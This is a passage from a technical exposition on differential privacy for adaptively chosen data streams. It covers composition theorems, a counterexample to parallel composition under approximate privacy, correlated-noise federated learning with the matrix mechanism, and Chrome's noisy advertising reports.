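If the second batch has three people in one stream and two in the other, the batches match again from the third onwards. The mechanism draws batch sizes from a distribution in which neighbouring sizes have similar probabilities, so both cases are almost equally likely. One insertion or deletion then changes at most two adjacent batches. The batches go to a mechanism such as the tree counter, which now treats each batch as a single update.

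The batch sizes range from U to 2U, where U is proportional to (1/ε) · log(1/δ), and ε and δ are the parts of the privacy budget used for buffering. Suppose the total budget is ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, and half of each goes to buffering. The construction uses half of that share for the random sizes, which gives U = 124, so each batch has 124 to 248 people.

The other half of the budget goes to the tree. Since Ana can affect two batches, the tree has to protect against two changes and can use only ε = 0.25 for each. Its noise is four times as large as it would be if the whole budget protected a single change.

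The adversary can also see when the mechanism publishes, and this timing could reveal the size of a batch. If the mechanism released each batch as soon as enough people had arrived, anyone could count the arrivals between two releases. The buffer therefore keeps a noisy running total of the batch sizes with a second private counter and schedules releases from that total. It also waits for some extra arrivals so that the queue always contains enough people to fill the next batch, even when the noisy total is too low.

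The drawback is a delay before each person's data affect the published result. After t arrivals, the number of people waiting is at most proportional to (1/ε) · log t · (log t + log(1/δ)), where ε and δ are the buffering parameters. A stricter privacy guarantee or a longer stream makes the wait longer. Between releases, the agency repeats its last published figure.

This limit on the queue holds whatever random values the mechanism draws, but it requires δ > 0. Under pure privacy, hiding a shift of one place would require unbounded random sizes, so no fixed limit on the delay could hold with certainty. Chan and colleagues expect the dependence on log t to be unavoidable for buffers that schedule releases with a private counter, but they haven't proved that every method needs it.

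The certification theorem covers the tree but not the buffer, because a person's arrival affects who is left in the queue. Chan and colleagues prove the buffer's privacy separately, and their proof also holds when later arrivals depend on published results. The proof assumes that every arrival has a unique label, so that the two versions of the stream can be matched person by person. The guarantee is for one arrival, so someone who appears k times gets the weaker protection for k separate changes.

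## Assigning people to groups after seeing earlier outputs

Suppose a health agency runs 1,000 testing sites and publishes each site's infection counts through a separate private mechanism with ε = 0.1. If each person visits only one site, and the published counts don't influence which one, parallel composition gives a total ε of 0.1. But people may pick a site after reading the counts, and the agency may open new sites where the counts are worrying. Each person's data still go to only one mechanism, though earlier outputs help determine which one.

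*Concurrent Composition for Differentially Private Continual Mechanisms* shows when the total stays at 0.1. It uses the hidden-bit game described earlier, but the adversary may now open any number of mechanisms, at any time, and alternate between them. For all but k of the mechanisms, the two messages in every pair the adversary sends must be identical. The other k may receive different but neighbouring data in the two versions of the game.

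k is 1 if each person visits one site, and 3 if each person may visit up to three. For one-shot mechanisms with fixed groups, the total privacy loss is that of k mechanisms, no matter how many are run.

The paper also proves a theorem for the case where every mechanism may receive different data. If k mechanisms have privacy parameters chosen in advance, all the bounds for k one-shot releases still hold when the data change during the interaction, even with δ > 0. The proof reduces each mechanism's data to the hidden bit and then applies Lyu's simulation. Henzinger, Safavi and Vadhan also extend that simulation to conversations of unlimited length. But under this theorem every mechanism adds to the total ε, so advanced composition gives about 27 for the 1,000 sites. A total of 0.1 requires a version of parallel composition.

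### When each dataset is complete at the start

Suppose the agency runs a series of studies and closes enrolment before each one begins. It may use published results from earlier studies to decide whom to enrol in the next. Each study's mechanism receives its full dataset at the start and then only answers queries.

Henzinger, Safavi and Vadhan prove that parallel composition holds for both pure and approximate privacy when people are assigned to studies based on earlier outputs. If each study is (ε, δ)-differentially private and each person takes part in at most k studies, the overall privacy guarantee is the same as for k one-shot mechanisms with those parameters. The number of studies can be unlimited.

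The proof simulates each study when it starts. If the two versions of its dataset are identical, the simulator runs the real mechanism on that dataset and doesn't need the hidden bit. If they differ, it makes one call to approximate randomized response and uses the result for the rest of that study. At most k studies require a call, and only those calls add to the privacy loss.

The adversary may have chosen Ana's study after reading the results of thousands of other studies. But those studies used different random numbers, and Ana's had not yet produced any output when she joined.

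The theorem also allows some changing data, but if the two versions of a mechanism's input differ at all, they must differ in the first message. For example, Ana could enrol on a study's opening day and send new measurements every week, as long as the study's own guarantee covers all her measurements. She could not join a study that was already publishing results.

### A counterexample with open enrolment

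If people can join later, parallel composition can fail for δ > 0. The counterexample in *Concurrent Composition for Differentially Private Continual Mechanisms* uses a mechanism that accepts two messages, each of them a single bit:

1. After the first message, it outputs "broken" with probability δ₀ and "working" otherwise, whatever the message was.
2. If it is broken, it outputs the second message unchanged. If it is working, it again outputs "broken" with probability δ₀ and "working" otherwise, ignoring the message.

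Neighbouring inputs differ in at most one of the two bits. The outputs depend on the inputs only if the mechanism breaks after the first message, so a single copy is (0, δ₀)-differentially private.

The adversary opens a copy and sends it the pair (0, 0). If the copy outputs "working", the adversary abandons it and opens another. If it outputs "broken", the adversary sends it the pair (0, 1). The broken copy outputs the bit it received, which is the hidden bit.

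Only one copy ever receives a pair with two different messages, so k is 1. If parallel composition held, the total δ would be δ₀. In fact, the adversary learns the hidden bit whenever at least one of the ℓ copies breaks, which has probability

1 − (1 − δ₀)^ℓ.

For δ₀ = 10⁻⁶, this gives:

| Copies opened | Probability of learning the hidden bit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 100,000 | 0.095 |
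| 1,000,000 | 0.63 |
| 5,000,000 | 0.993 |

Ordinary composition gives these same values of δ when it counts every copy, so sending the target's data to only one copy does not reduce δ.

A larger ε would not help either. With a million copies, the adversary sees a final output of 1 with probability 0.63 if the hidden bit is 1 and with probability 0 if it is 0. Since e^ε times zero is zero for any ε, δ must be at least 0.63.

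The usual proof of parallel composition compares the mechanisms one by one. All but one receive the same input in both versions, so their outputs have the same distribution. The remaining mechanism contributes at most its own ε and δ. This proof assumes that the choice of the remaining mechanism doesn't depend on that mechanism's random numbers. The counterexample violates this assumption because the adversary chooses a copy based on what that copy has already output.

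Any copy chosen in advance fails with probability δ₀, which is one in a million. But the adversary sends the sensitive data only to a copy that has already failed. The i-th copy is the first to fail with probability δ₀(1 − δ₀)^(i−1), so the probability that the sensitive data reaches a failed copy is the sum of these terms over all the copies.

Closing enrolment prevents this attack. The adversary sends each copy the same first message in both versions, so under the rule for closed studies, its later messages to that copy must also be the same in both versions.

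### Why the rule survives under pure privacy

With pure privacy, parallel composition holds even for people who join late. For k = 1, we can prove this by comparing the probability of a single transcript with and without Ana's data. Suppose her data go to site 17 in that transcript. Every other site receives the same data either way, so the factors for those sites cancel in the ratio. This leaves the ratio between the probabilities of site 17's complete list of outputs on two neighbouring streams, which is at most e^ε.

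This bound holds for every possible list of outputs, including the ones that led Ana to choose site 17. The site's outputs before she arrived had the same probability in both versions, so the later outputs alone must satisfy the bound, whatever the earlier ones were. A purely private mechanism therefore can't enter a state in which it reveals the next person's data with certainty.

For larger k, the same argument gives a total of kε. To obtain the smaller totals of advanced composition as well, Henzinger, Safavi and Vadhan return to the simulation by Vadhan and Wang, which uses randomized response to choose between two systems, T₀ and T₁. Suppose the inputs so far are identical in both versions, so that a given list of answers has the same probability p in each. The formula for both T₀ and T₁ then gives

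(e^ε · p − p) / (e^ε − 1) = p.

Both systems behave exactly like the real mechanism until the inputs first differ, so the simulator can wait until then to call randomized response. If a mechanism's inputs never differ, the simulator doesn't need to make the call.

At most k mechanisms need to be called, so every composition theorem for k purely private one-shot releases applies. Suppose the agency runs 5,000 sites with ε = 0.1 each, and nobody visits more than 100 of them. With δ = 10⁻⁶, advanced composition gives a total ε of about 6.3, the same as if there were only 100 sites. Each site's mechanism must be purely private, though the overall guarantee may have δ > 0.

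In the counterexample, the simulator can't delay its call to approximate randomized response until the inputs differ. The call reveals the hidden bit with probability δ₀, and the simulator has to output "broken" in exactly those cases. It must select "broken" or "working" after the first message, while the inputs are still identical, so it needs a call for every copy. If it instead selected "broken" at random and made the call later, the call would reveal the bit only one time in a million, but a real broken copy always reveals it.

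Henzinger, Safavi and Vadhan leave open whether some form of parallel composition holds for approximate privacy and changing data if the total δ is allowed to be larger. Suppose 1,000 sites each have ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁹, and each person visits one of them. If such a result holds, the total ε might stay at 0.1 while δ rises to about 10⁻⁶. The counterexample doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that δ must grow. The proven bound counts all 1,000 sites for each person, and gives a similar δ but a total ε of about 27.

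### Dividing a stream into intervals

Algorithms that manage their own private components, such as a mechanism that Henzinger, Sricharan and Steiner published in 2023, can also use these theorems. Suppose each patient's record lists which of d symptoms they have, and an agency continually publishes the number of cases of the most common symptom. The mechanism works for this figure and for any other computed from the symptom counts, as long as it never falls when the counts rise and one person can change it by at most 1.

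The mechanism divides the stream into intervals. During each interval, a sparse vector mechanism adds every new record to its running counts and tests whether the figure has passed a threshold. While the answer is "below", the agency repeats its last published figure. When the answer is "above", the interval ends and three things happen:

- The totals for the interval go to d private counters, one for each symptom, which produce the new published figure.
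- A Laplace mechanism makes another noisy comparison to decide whether to raise the threshold.
- A new sparse vector mechanism starts for the next interval.

Ana's record falls in only one interval, but earlier outputs determine where that interval begins and ends. The sparse vector mechanism may also have returned "below" thousands of times before she arrives, so the theorem for closed enrolment does not apply. We can use the theorem for pure privacy instead, because every sparse vector mechanism here is purely private with parameter ε/3.

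The sparse vector mechanisms therefore have a total privacy loss of at most ε/3, and so do the Laplace mechanisms. The d counters also have a total loss of at most ε/3, with each limited to ε/(3d) because Ana may have every symptom. Adding the three bounds gives ε for the whole stream. With ε = 1 and 1,000 intervals, adding a separate bound for each sparse vector mechanism would give about 333 for these mechanisms, instead of 1/3.

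This accounting is valid only if the algorithm that manages the components doesn't leak anything itself, since it handles the raw records. *Concurrent Composition for Differentially Private Continual Mechanisms* gives general conditions that ensure this:

- The managing algorithm uses raw data only to prepare inputs for its private components.
- It makes every other decision from the components' outputs, including when to start a new component and what to publish.
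- If the components' outputs so far are the same, two neighbouring streams must lead to inputs that the composition theorem allows.

The proof that these conditions are enough uses two hypothetical copies of the managing algorithm, one running on each stream. Both copies receive the same outputs from the components, so they make the same decisions and differ only in the inputs they prepare. Together they produce the pairs of messages that an adversary would send in the hidden-bit game. The managing algorithm therefore adds no privacy loss.

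The d counters may also be approximately private. If together they are (ε/3, δ)-differentially private, the whole mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private. The δ doesn't grow with the number of intervals, because the same counters run throughout. The original proof for this version covered only fixed streams, but the new one also covers streams that depend on the published figures.

### Limiting connections in a network

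*Node Differential Privacy via Node-Stable Graph Projections* (Aden-Ali, Sealfon and colleagues, 2026) uses parallel composition for data about connections between people, such as emails. The goal is node differential privacy, which protects each person together with all of their connections. Since one person might be connected to everyone else, an algorithm usually has to limit how many connections it uses from each person.

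Limiting how many connections an algorithm keeps per person can make the result depend heavily on one person. Suppose six people stand in a row, each connected to the next, and the algorithm may keep only one connection per person. It works from left to right and keeps 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6. If Ana joins at the left end, it keeps Ana–1, 2–3 and 4–5 instead. Adding her replaces every connection the algorithm kept before, and would do so even in a much longer row.

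The new algorithm makes each person's limit slightly random:

1. It gives each person a private counter, which raises a flag when a noisy count of their kept connections passes a noisy threshold.
2. It goes through all pairs of people in a fixed order. If a pair is connected and neither person's flag is up, it keeps the connection and adds 1 to both counters. Otherwise it adds 0 to both.

With high probability, each person's flag goes up when the person has between D and D̂ connections, where D is the intended limit and D̂ is somewhat higher. The counters use the sparse vector technique and satisfy pure differential privacy.

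We now compare the network with and without Ana. When the algorithm keeps her connection to Ben, Ben's counter receives a 1 instead of a 0. The noise hides this difference, because a slightly different noise value would have made his flag go up at the same moment without her. If the flags go up at the same moments in both versions, the algorithm makes the same decisions about everyone else's connections.

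Ana's own counter limits her to D̂ kept connections, except with small probability, so at most D̂ other counters receive different inputs. The set of affected counters depends on the flags already up, and each counter may have processed many pairs before reaching Ana's pair. The theorem for pure privacy and changing data covers this case, with k = D̂.

For example, suppose Ana affects at most 100 of a million counters, each with ε = 0.01. With δ = 10⁻⁶, the formula that Aden-Ali and colleagues use gives a total ε of about 0.53. Applying it to all million counters would give about 103. Accuracy limits how small each counter's ε can be, because a smaller ε requires more noise, and the gap between D and D̂ has to grow in proportion to log(n/δ) divided by that counter's ε, where n is the number of people.

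The algorithm doesn't publish the reduced network, which may still contain real connections. It passes the network to another algorithm that has node differential privacy for networks with at most D̂ connections per person. The privacy parameters of the two steps add up.

The algorithm itself plays the adversary's role, because the flags influence which inputs it sends to the counters next. Aden-Ali and colleagues were surprised to need a theory of adaptive adversaries for a process that involves no outside analyst. They know of no proof that works without this theory or a similarly general argument.

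### Counting points around cluster centres

Clustering algorithms summarize a set of points by a few centres, chosen so that most points are close to a centre. An agency might use clustering to place mobile clinics near recent cases. *Online Differentially Private Consistent Clustering* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) presents a private method for clustering points that arrive one at a time.

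The algorithm publishes a growing list of candidate centres and keeps a private counter for each. It assigns each new point to the nearest centre published so far, adding 1 to that centre's counter and 0 to the others. After each point arrives, it publishes as many copies of each centre as that centre's noisy count. These copies are a private substitute for the original points, so any ordinary online clustering algorithm can use them without further privacy loss.

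Removing Ana's point changes the input of only one counter. The published centres determine which one, and that counter may already have been running for a long time. The counters have pure privacy, so the theorem again applies with k = 1. If each counter has ε = 0.5 and the algorithm publishes 500 centres, the counters together still have ε = 0.5 rather than 250.

Cohen and colleagues can't use parallel composition for the part of the algorithm that finds the centres. This part keeps a sample of the arriving points, in which points far from existing centres are more likely to be included, and occasionally runs a private search for dense groups in that sample. If Ana's point enters the sample, it stays there for every later search, so the privacy losses from the searches add up. To limit the total loss, the algorithm estimates the sample's size with another private counter and searches again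 only after enough new points have entered.

The sample also has a maximum size, so removing Ana's point can make room for a later one that would otherwise have been left out. The two versions of the sample can then differ in two points, so the proof counts twice the usual ε for each search. The counters avoid this problem because they have no size limit. Ben's assignment depends only on his own location and the published centres, so once those centres are fixed, Ana's presence can't move him to another counter.

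The privacy proof allows later points to depend on the published centres, but the accuracy proof covers only streams fixed in advance. Cohen and colleagues know of no accuracy analysis for streams that depend on earlier centres, even among non-private algorithms that, like theirs, limit how often the centres change.

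## Federated learning with correlated noise and changing participants

A phone keyboard can learn to predict words from what its users type while their messages stay on their phones. In federated learning, a server sends the current model to a group of phones, each phone trains it briefly on its own data, and the server combines the changes into a new model. The changes and the finished model can still reveal what people typed, so the server adds noise before it publishes anything.

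DP-FTRL (differentially private follow-the-regularized-leader) is a training method that uses correlated noise, meaning the noise in one round depends on noise from earlier rounds. Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning*, report that this kind of noise protected the first production neural network trained directly on user data with an announced formal privacy guarantee. The server in this section is honest, which means it follows the procedure and keeps the raw updates and the noise secret. A later section covers servers that don't.

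### One round of training

Takagi and Hasegawa (2025), in *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting*, divide the server's work into planning and aggregation. With the phones' part included, a round has five steps:

1. The server chooses a cohort from the phones that are available, using its record of who took part before.
2. Each phone in the cohort downloads the current model, trains it for a few steps on its own data, and computes how far the parameters moved. This list of changes is its update.
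3. If the update is longer than a fixed clipping bound, the phone shrinks it to that length. The bound is 1 in the examples below.
4. The server adds up the updates and adds noise, part of which cancels noise from earlier rounds.
5. The server adjusts the model by the noisy total, scaled by the cohort size and a learning rate, and publishes the result.

Everything a phone sends comes from a single clipped update, so the privacy guarantee can cover all the data on that phone rather than just one message.

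### Cancelling earlier noise

The model after 100 rounds is the starting model plus the scaled sum of 100 noisy updates. That sum is a running total, like the one the tree counter estimates, so the model's accuracy depends on the error in the total. When each round adds independent noise, this error accumulates.

In a two-round example with total updates g₁ and g₂ and independent Gaussian noise z₁ and z₂, each with variance 1, DP-FTRL might publish g₁ + z₁ in the first round and g₂ + z₂ − ½z₁ in the second. The second update is noisier than it would be with z₂ alone, but the noise in the running total is ½z₁ + z₂, which has variance 1.25 instead of the 2 that z₁ + z₂ would have.

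Pillutla and colleagues simulated a run of 40 steps. At the same level of privacy, a well-chosen pattern of noise cancellation raised the average error of individual updates from 1.10 to 1.70 but cut that of the running totals from 6.02 to 2.34. When each client joins only once, the largest squared error with independent noise grows in proportion to the number of rounds, n. Cancelling a suitable fraction of the previous round's fresh noise reduces this growth to about √n, and the best patterns reduce it to a power of log n.

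### Why round-by-round accounting fails

The simplest approach, working out the privacy loss of each round separately and then applying a composition theorem, goes wrong here. To see how, we measure the loss by Gaussian differential privacy, a special case of the hypothesis-testing version described earlier. A mechanism has parameter μ if telling two neighbouring datasets apart from its output is at least as hard as telling whether a single number came from a normal distribution with mean 0 or one with mean μ, both with standard deviation 1. If we compose Gaussian mechanisms with independent noise, the squares of their μ values add up.

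In the two-round example, suppose z₁ and z₂ have standard deviation 1. The noise in the second round then has variance 1.25, and treating the rounds as separate mechanisms gives the middle column:

| Rounds the client joins | μ, treating rounds as separate | True μ |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 1.000 | 1.118 |
| Second only | 0.894 | 1.000 |
| Both | 1.342 | 1.803 |

Every figure in the middle column is too low because the rounds share z₁. Suppose Ana joins only the first round. An observer who knows everyone else's updates can subtract g₂ from the second output to get z₂ − ½z₁. This gives partial information about z₁, the noise that hid Ana's update, so she loses some privacy in a round she did not join.

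A client's total influence also depends on every round it joins, so the server can't set the noise for one round without knowing how often a client may return. Later updates depend on earlier models, too.

Ordinary private training often relies on a discount that is unavailable here. If each client joins a round independently with probability p, and nobody learns who joined, an (ε, δ) guarantee for that round improves to

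(ln(1 + p(e^ε − 1)), pδ).

With p = 0.001, an ε of 1 falls to about 0.0017 and an ε of 10 to about 3.1. But phones usually take part only while they are idle, charging and on unmetered Wi-Fi, so the available group changes with the time of day. The server can't draw a uniform random sample from phones it can't reach, and outsiders would find it hard to verify that a sample was uniform.

### The whole run as one Gaussian mechanism

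The matrix mechanism avoids these problems by analysing all the rounds together. Let G be a matrix with one row for each round's total update, and Z a matrix of fresh Gaussian noise with one row per round. A third matrix, C, sets the pattern of cancellation. The published updates are

G + C⁻¹Z = C⁻¹(CG + Z).

The noise on the left is correlated, while on the right the server appears to add independent noise to CG and then multiply the result by C⁻¹. The multiplication uses no raw data, so it is post-processing, as is computing the models from the published updates. The whole run is therefore a single Gaussian mechanism applied to CG.

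In the two-round example, C = [[1, 0], [½, 1]]. The rows of CG + Z are g₁ + z₁ and ½g₁ + g₂ + z₂. Subtracting half of the first row from the second gives g₂ + z₂ − ½z₁, which is what the server published.

The privacy parameter μ is the sensitivity of CG divided by the standard deviation of the noise in Z. The sensitivity is the largest distance that one client's data can move CG, measured as if the matrix were one long list of numbers. If Ana joins only the first round with an update u₁ of length 1, she adds u₁ to the first row of CG and ½u₁ to the second, which moves CG by √(1² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.118.

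If she joins both rounds, she adds u₁ to the first row and ½u₁ + u₂ to the second. The worst case is two updates of length 1 in the same direction, which give √(1² + 1.5²) = 1.803. A client often sends similar updates in both rounds, because her data may change little between them.

Suppose the server expects each client to join once and sets the noise to 1.118, which gives μ = 1, or an ε of about 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵. A client who joins both rounds has μ = 1.61 and an ε of about 7.7 at the same δ. The server would have to raise the noise to 1.803 to give that client μ = 1.

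Repeated participation can also remove the benefit of cancellation. With μ = 1 and single participation, the correlated noise in the final total has a standard deviation of 1.25, compared with 1.41 for independent noise. If clients may join both rounds, the figures are 2.02 and 2.00, so the correlated noise is slightly worse.

### Participation schemas

A participation schema is the list of patterns of rounds in which one client may take part. Under a given schema, two versions of G are neighbours if they differ only in the rounds of one allowed pattern and the difference in each of those rounds has length at most 1.

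Pillutla and colleagues use zero-out adjacency when clients can join several times. This compares a run that includes Ana's updates with one that replaces them with zeros. Everyone, including Ana, keeps the same place in each cohort. If the comparison instead replaced Ana's data with someone else's, an update could change from u to −u, which would double the sensitivity.

These are some common schemas:

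| Schema | Rounds a client may join | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Single participation | Any one round | Large populations |
| Full participation | Every round | Small datasets with ample computing power |
| Cyclic participation | One fixed round in each pass through the data | Data centres |
| Minimum separation | At most k rounds, each at least b after the last | Phones |

A cyclic schema might require a phone to join rounds 3, 403 and 803, but the phone could be in use or offline at those times. Minimum separation is easier to enforce because each phone only has to store the last round it joined and wait at least b rounds before joining again. In a run of 2,000 rounds with b = 400, no phone can take part more than five times.

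Choquette-Choo, McMahan and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Epoch Matrix Factorization Mechanisms for Private Machine Learning*, extended the matrix mechanism to several participations on adaptive streams. For a schema Π, the sensitivity satisfies

sensitivity² = max over patterns π in Π of Σ cₛ · cₜ,

where cₜ is column t of C and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of rounds s and t in π, including s = t. The formula is exact if none of these products is negative. Otherwise, replacing the products with their absolute values gives an upper bound.

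In the two-round example, the columns have squared lengths of 1.25 and 1. Their inner product, which measures how much the influence of one participation overlaps with that of the other, is ½. The total is 1.25 + 1 + 2 × ½ = 3.25, whose square root is about 1.803.

Spacing out a client's participations can remove this overlap. Suppose the server continues for many rounds and in each one subtracts half of the noise it added in the previous round. C then has 1s on its diagonal and ½s just below it. A client who joins ten rounds in a row has a sensitivity of 4.64. If the schema requires at least two rounds between participations, no two columns overlap and the sensitivity for ten participations falls to 3.54. With independent noise, it would be √10, or 3.16.

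More generally, if each column's non-zero entries cover at most b consecutive rounds, and participations are at least b rounds apart, the sensitivity is at most √k times the length of the longest column. This structure also limits how many past noise vectors the server has to store. Each vector has one entry per model parameter, so storing thousands can be impractical.

Finding the worst pattern can be difficult because the number of patterns with minimum separation can grow as fast as nᵏ. It is simple, however, if the entries of C are non-negative, constant along each diagonal and non-increasing away from the main diagonal. The worst pattern is then to join in the first round and return as soon and as often as the schema allows.

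With no limit on participation, computing the sensitivity is NP-hard for a general C. Pillutla and colleagues prove that, also without a limit, independent noise minimizes the largest error in the running totals. The two-round example, where correlated noise lost its advantage, is a small case of this result.

Limits on participation also restrict cohort size. A run with 2,000 rounds and 5,000 phones per round needs ten million participations. If only one million people have the app, at least one must take part ten times or more. Larger cohorts reduce the noise in each average update, but with a fixed population they also make people take part more often, which offsets only part of the gain. In a calculation by Pillutla and colleagues with 2,048 steps and about 4,000 examples, batches of 256 gave nearly the same error as using every example at every step, with a sixteenth of the computation.

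### Updates that depend on earlier models

The sensitivity calculation counts only Ana's own updates. In a real run, removing her data would change the first model she contributed to, which would then change everyone's later updates. So the two versions of G could differ in almost every later row.

Denisov and colleagues prove that the calculation is still valid when the noise is Gaussian. If CG changes by at most κ between any two neighbouring streams fixed in advance, and the noise is large enough to give a privacy guarantee for fixed streams, then the same guarantee holds, with the same parameters, when an adversary chooses each update after seeing the earlier outputs.

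The proof compares two runs that have published the same models so far. Ben's phone starts from the same model in both and returns the same update. Only Ana's updates differ, so each new row of CG differs by a vector that depends only on her updates up to that round. An adversary can choose the length and direction of this vector in response to earlier outputs, but the squared lengths of these vectors sum to at most κ² over the whole run.

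Independent Gaussian noise is spread equally in all directions, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing a particular direction. If the vector has length d and the noise has standard deviation ν, the privacy loss in that round follows a normal distribution with mean d²/(2ν²) and variance d²/ν², both proportional to d². The total loss therefore has the same distribution as in a single release with a difference of κ, however the adversary divides κ² between rounds. If the adversary leaves some of κ² unused, we can add an imaginary final round that uses the rest, which can only help the adversary.

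This is why Gaussian queries on the full dataset also work with the exact-accounting filters described earlier. An adversary can choose when privacy loss occurs but can't change the distribution of the total loss.

The argument requires each row of CG to depend only on the current and earlier updates. Some choices of C break this rule, although the server can still produce its outputs on time. Denisov and colleagues handle these cases by rotating C and the noise together. A suitable rotation gives a new matrix that follows the rule, and the rotated Gaussian noise has the same distribution as the original noise. The published outputs therefore have the same distribution, so the proof for the new matrix also applies to the original matrix.

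With other noise distributions, a mechanism can be private for fixed inputs but not for adaptive ones. In a counterexample by Denisov and colleagues, the mechanism adds ordinary Gaussian noise to its first output, a long list of numbers. It adds similar noise to its second output, but much less of it along the direction of the first noise vector. If the inputs are fixed, this direction is almost certainly nearly perpendicular to the difference between the second inputs, so the weaker noise reveals little. An adaptive adversary can learn the direction from the first output and choose two second inputs that differ along it, where there is little noise to hide the difference. The theorem does not apply because the two noise vectors are not jointly Gaussian, even though the second is Gaussian given the first.

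### Clients who come and go

The theorem also lets participation depend on the published models. In the hidden-bit game, the adversary can decide whether Ana joins round 300 after seeing the first 299 models. The game only checks that her rounds so far could still form an allowed pattern. If she joins and the minimum separation is 400 rounds, the game rejects any further difference in her updates before round 700. The server doesn't need her pattern in advance, but it has to set the noise for the worst allowed pattern, even if most people join only once.

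Takagi and Hasegawa argue that the server has to choose cohorts adaptively in practice. If it fixed every cohort in advance, it could lose a lot of useful data when phones dropped out. In some applications, users also collect data at unpredictable times, and the server needs to include those who have new data.

Under zero-out adjacency, the sensitivity calculation assumes that Ana keeps her place in the plan, so it does not cover how later cohorts would change if Ben took her place and then had to wait before joining again. Hiding whether she participated at all requires other methods, such as the randomized buffering of Chan and colleagues.

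Another approach is for each machine to cancel its own earlier noise. In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Convex Optimization* (2025), a machine adds noise to its update before sending it, saves that noise, and subtracts it the next time it takes part. The server keeps a running total of what it receives. A machine that joins rounds 3, 50 and 90 contributes noise of y₃, then y₅₀ − y₃, then y₉₀ − y₅₀. Only y₉₀ remains in the total, however long the gaps between rounds. Each time, the machine uses a new training example and sends a weighted difference between that example's gradients at the current and previous models.

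Correlated noise can also help without a central server. *Unified Privacy Guarantees for Decentralized Learning via Matrix Factorization* (2025) applies the matrix mechanism to participants who exchange messages directly. Earlier methods for this setting used correlations chosen to make the privacy proof possible rather than to give the best accuracy. The paper's algorithm, MAFALDA-SGD, optimizes the correlations and significantly outperforms those methods.

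### Sampling and accuracy

In a data centre, where all the data are available, training can combine correlated noise with secret random sampling. One method divides the examples into groups, cycles through the groups, and samples at random from the current one. More groups allow noise to cancel over more rounds, but they reduce the privacy gained from sampling, because each example has fewer rounds in which it might appear. Pillutla and colleagues calculate that most of the improvement comes from correlated noise at ε = 10, but that sampling adds a substantial further improvement at ε = 1 when batches are small.

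The discount is valid only for the sampling method that the training uses. Academic papers have often calculated it as if each example joined each batch independently, while the software used fixed-size batches. Pillutla and colleagues say real applications should not do this, because the two methods can provide different levels of privacy. Nobody has yet found tight sensitivity bounds for correlated noise when the software reshuffles the data before every pass.

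Pillutla and colleagues reproduce a 2023 comparison of accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, with δ = 10⁻⁵. At ε of 3 or more, training with correlated noise and no sampling was more accurate than training with independent noise and sampling. Correlated noise with sampling was more accurate than independent noise at every ε tested. The network had only about half a million parameters and was trained in batches of 500. Larger models with larger batches reach much higher accuracy under the same privacy budgets, so the comparison is better evidence about the choice of noise than about the best accuracy that private training can achieve.

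Denisov and colleagues ran a test closer to the keyboard example. They trained a model to predict the next word in posts on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, using data from 342,477 users over 2,048 rounds. Each user took part at most once, so they didn't need a schema with repeated participation. At ε = 18.9, their best version closed more than two-thirds of the accuracy gap between the previous best private method for a single pass and training without privacy.

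An ε of 18.9 is a very weak guarantee. Denisov and colleagues estimate that the same accuracy would be possible at ε = 1.36 and δ = 10⁻⁷ if the number of users and the cohort size were both ten times larger. Even that larger population would be far smaller than the user base of a major phone keyboard.

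## Chrome's advertising reports

Published statistics also affect later data in online advertising. A shop that learns which ads led to sales will change its ads and prices, which changes who buys next. Shops have usually linked ads to sales with third-party cookies, small files that let a company recognize the same browser on different websites and so track people across the web.

Google built two interfaces for measuring ads in Chrome without third-party cookies. Attribution Reporting links purchases to the ads that preceded them, and Private Aggregation produces more general totals, such as the number of people who saw a campaign. Ghazi and colleagues, who work at Google, report that about 22.1% of Chrome page loads used Attribution Reporting on 1 February 2025, and about 3.5% used Private Aggregation. Google has since decided to retire both.

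### From a shoe ad to a noisy total

Suppose a blog shows Ana an ad for shoes on 18 November, as part of a Thanksgiving campaign. An advertising company measures the campaign for the shop and has code on both websites. In the example that Ghazi and colleagues use, Attribution Reporting then works as follows:

1. When the ad appears, the company's code asks Chrome to record it. The record contains the shop's web address, the kinds of shoe in the ad, an expiry date of 21 November and the label "Thanksgiving".
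2. Ana buys sneakers for $70 on the shop's website before the ad expires. The company's code there tells Chrome about the purchase, and Chrome matches it to the most recent suitable ad.
3. Chrome creates a report with a random ID, a key that combines the campaign with the type of purchase, and the value 70. It encrypts the key and the value and sends the report to the company.
4. The company gathers reports from many browsers and sends a batch to an aggregation service. The service runs in an enclave and holds the decryption key.
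5. The service adds up the values for each key that the company asked about, adds noise and returns the totals.

Chrome's empty reports for unmatched purchases look the same to the company, which can't read the encrypted part, and the service ignores them.

Chrome limits each ad display's influence by capping the total of the values in its reports at 65,536 and separately capping the number of reports. Purchases that would exceed either limit do not count towards that ad. The service adds discrete (whole-number) Laplace noise with a scale of 65,536/ε. At ε = 64, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1,450.

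The company chooses the unit of value. If it records purchases in dollars, the noise in each total is about $1,450. Recording them in cents reduces the noise to about $14.50, but a single ad display can then account for at most $655.36 of sales.

### How the reports change the data

Suppose the first total shows that the campaign has sold few sandals. The shop might cut the price the next day, and more people would buy them. The advertising company might also move the campaign to other websites. The next batch of reports therefore depends on the noise in the first total.

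The company can also change how it measures purchases, such as by switching from dollars to cents after seeing that most are small. Even if each report can be used only once, the company can look at the last total before deciding which unused reports to put in the next batch.

Google had proposed letting companies put the same report into several batches. A company could then ask for total sales, see a surprising figure, and ask for sales in one region. The service Google ran allowed each report in only one batch, but the privacy proof covers both versions.

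### The adversary supplies the data and the query

Ghazi and colleagues represent the shop, the advertising company and everyone who reacts to them as one adversary. In each round, the adversary reads all the earlier answers and supplies two things:

- a database of new ad displays and purchases, including which purchase belongs to which ad;
- a query, which specifies the reports to aggregate, the privacy parameters for this request, and the rule for turning an ad and a purchase into a key and a value.

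The mechanism adds the new data to its stored reports and returns noisy totals. The adversary writes the database, so it knows more than a real company, which doesn't know which purchases belong to which ads. This makes the guarantee stronger, because the bound then holds whatever the real data are.

The guarantee protects one privacy unit, x, which for Attribution Reporting is a single display of an ad. Let M be the real mechanism and M⁻ˣ the same mechanism with x removed from the database in every round. For every adversary A, every unit x and every set W of possible lists of answers,

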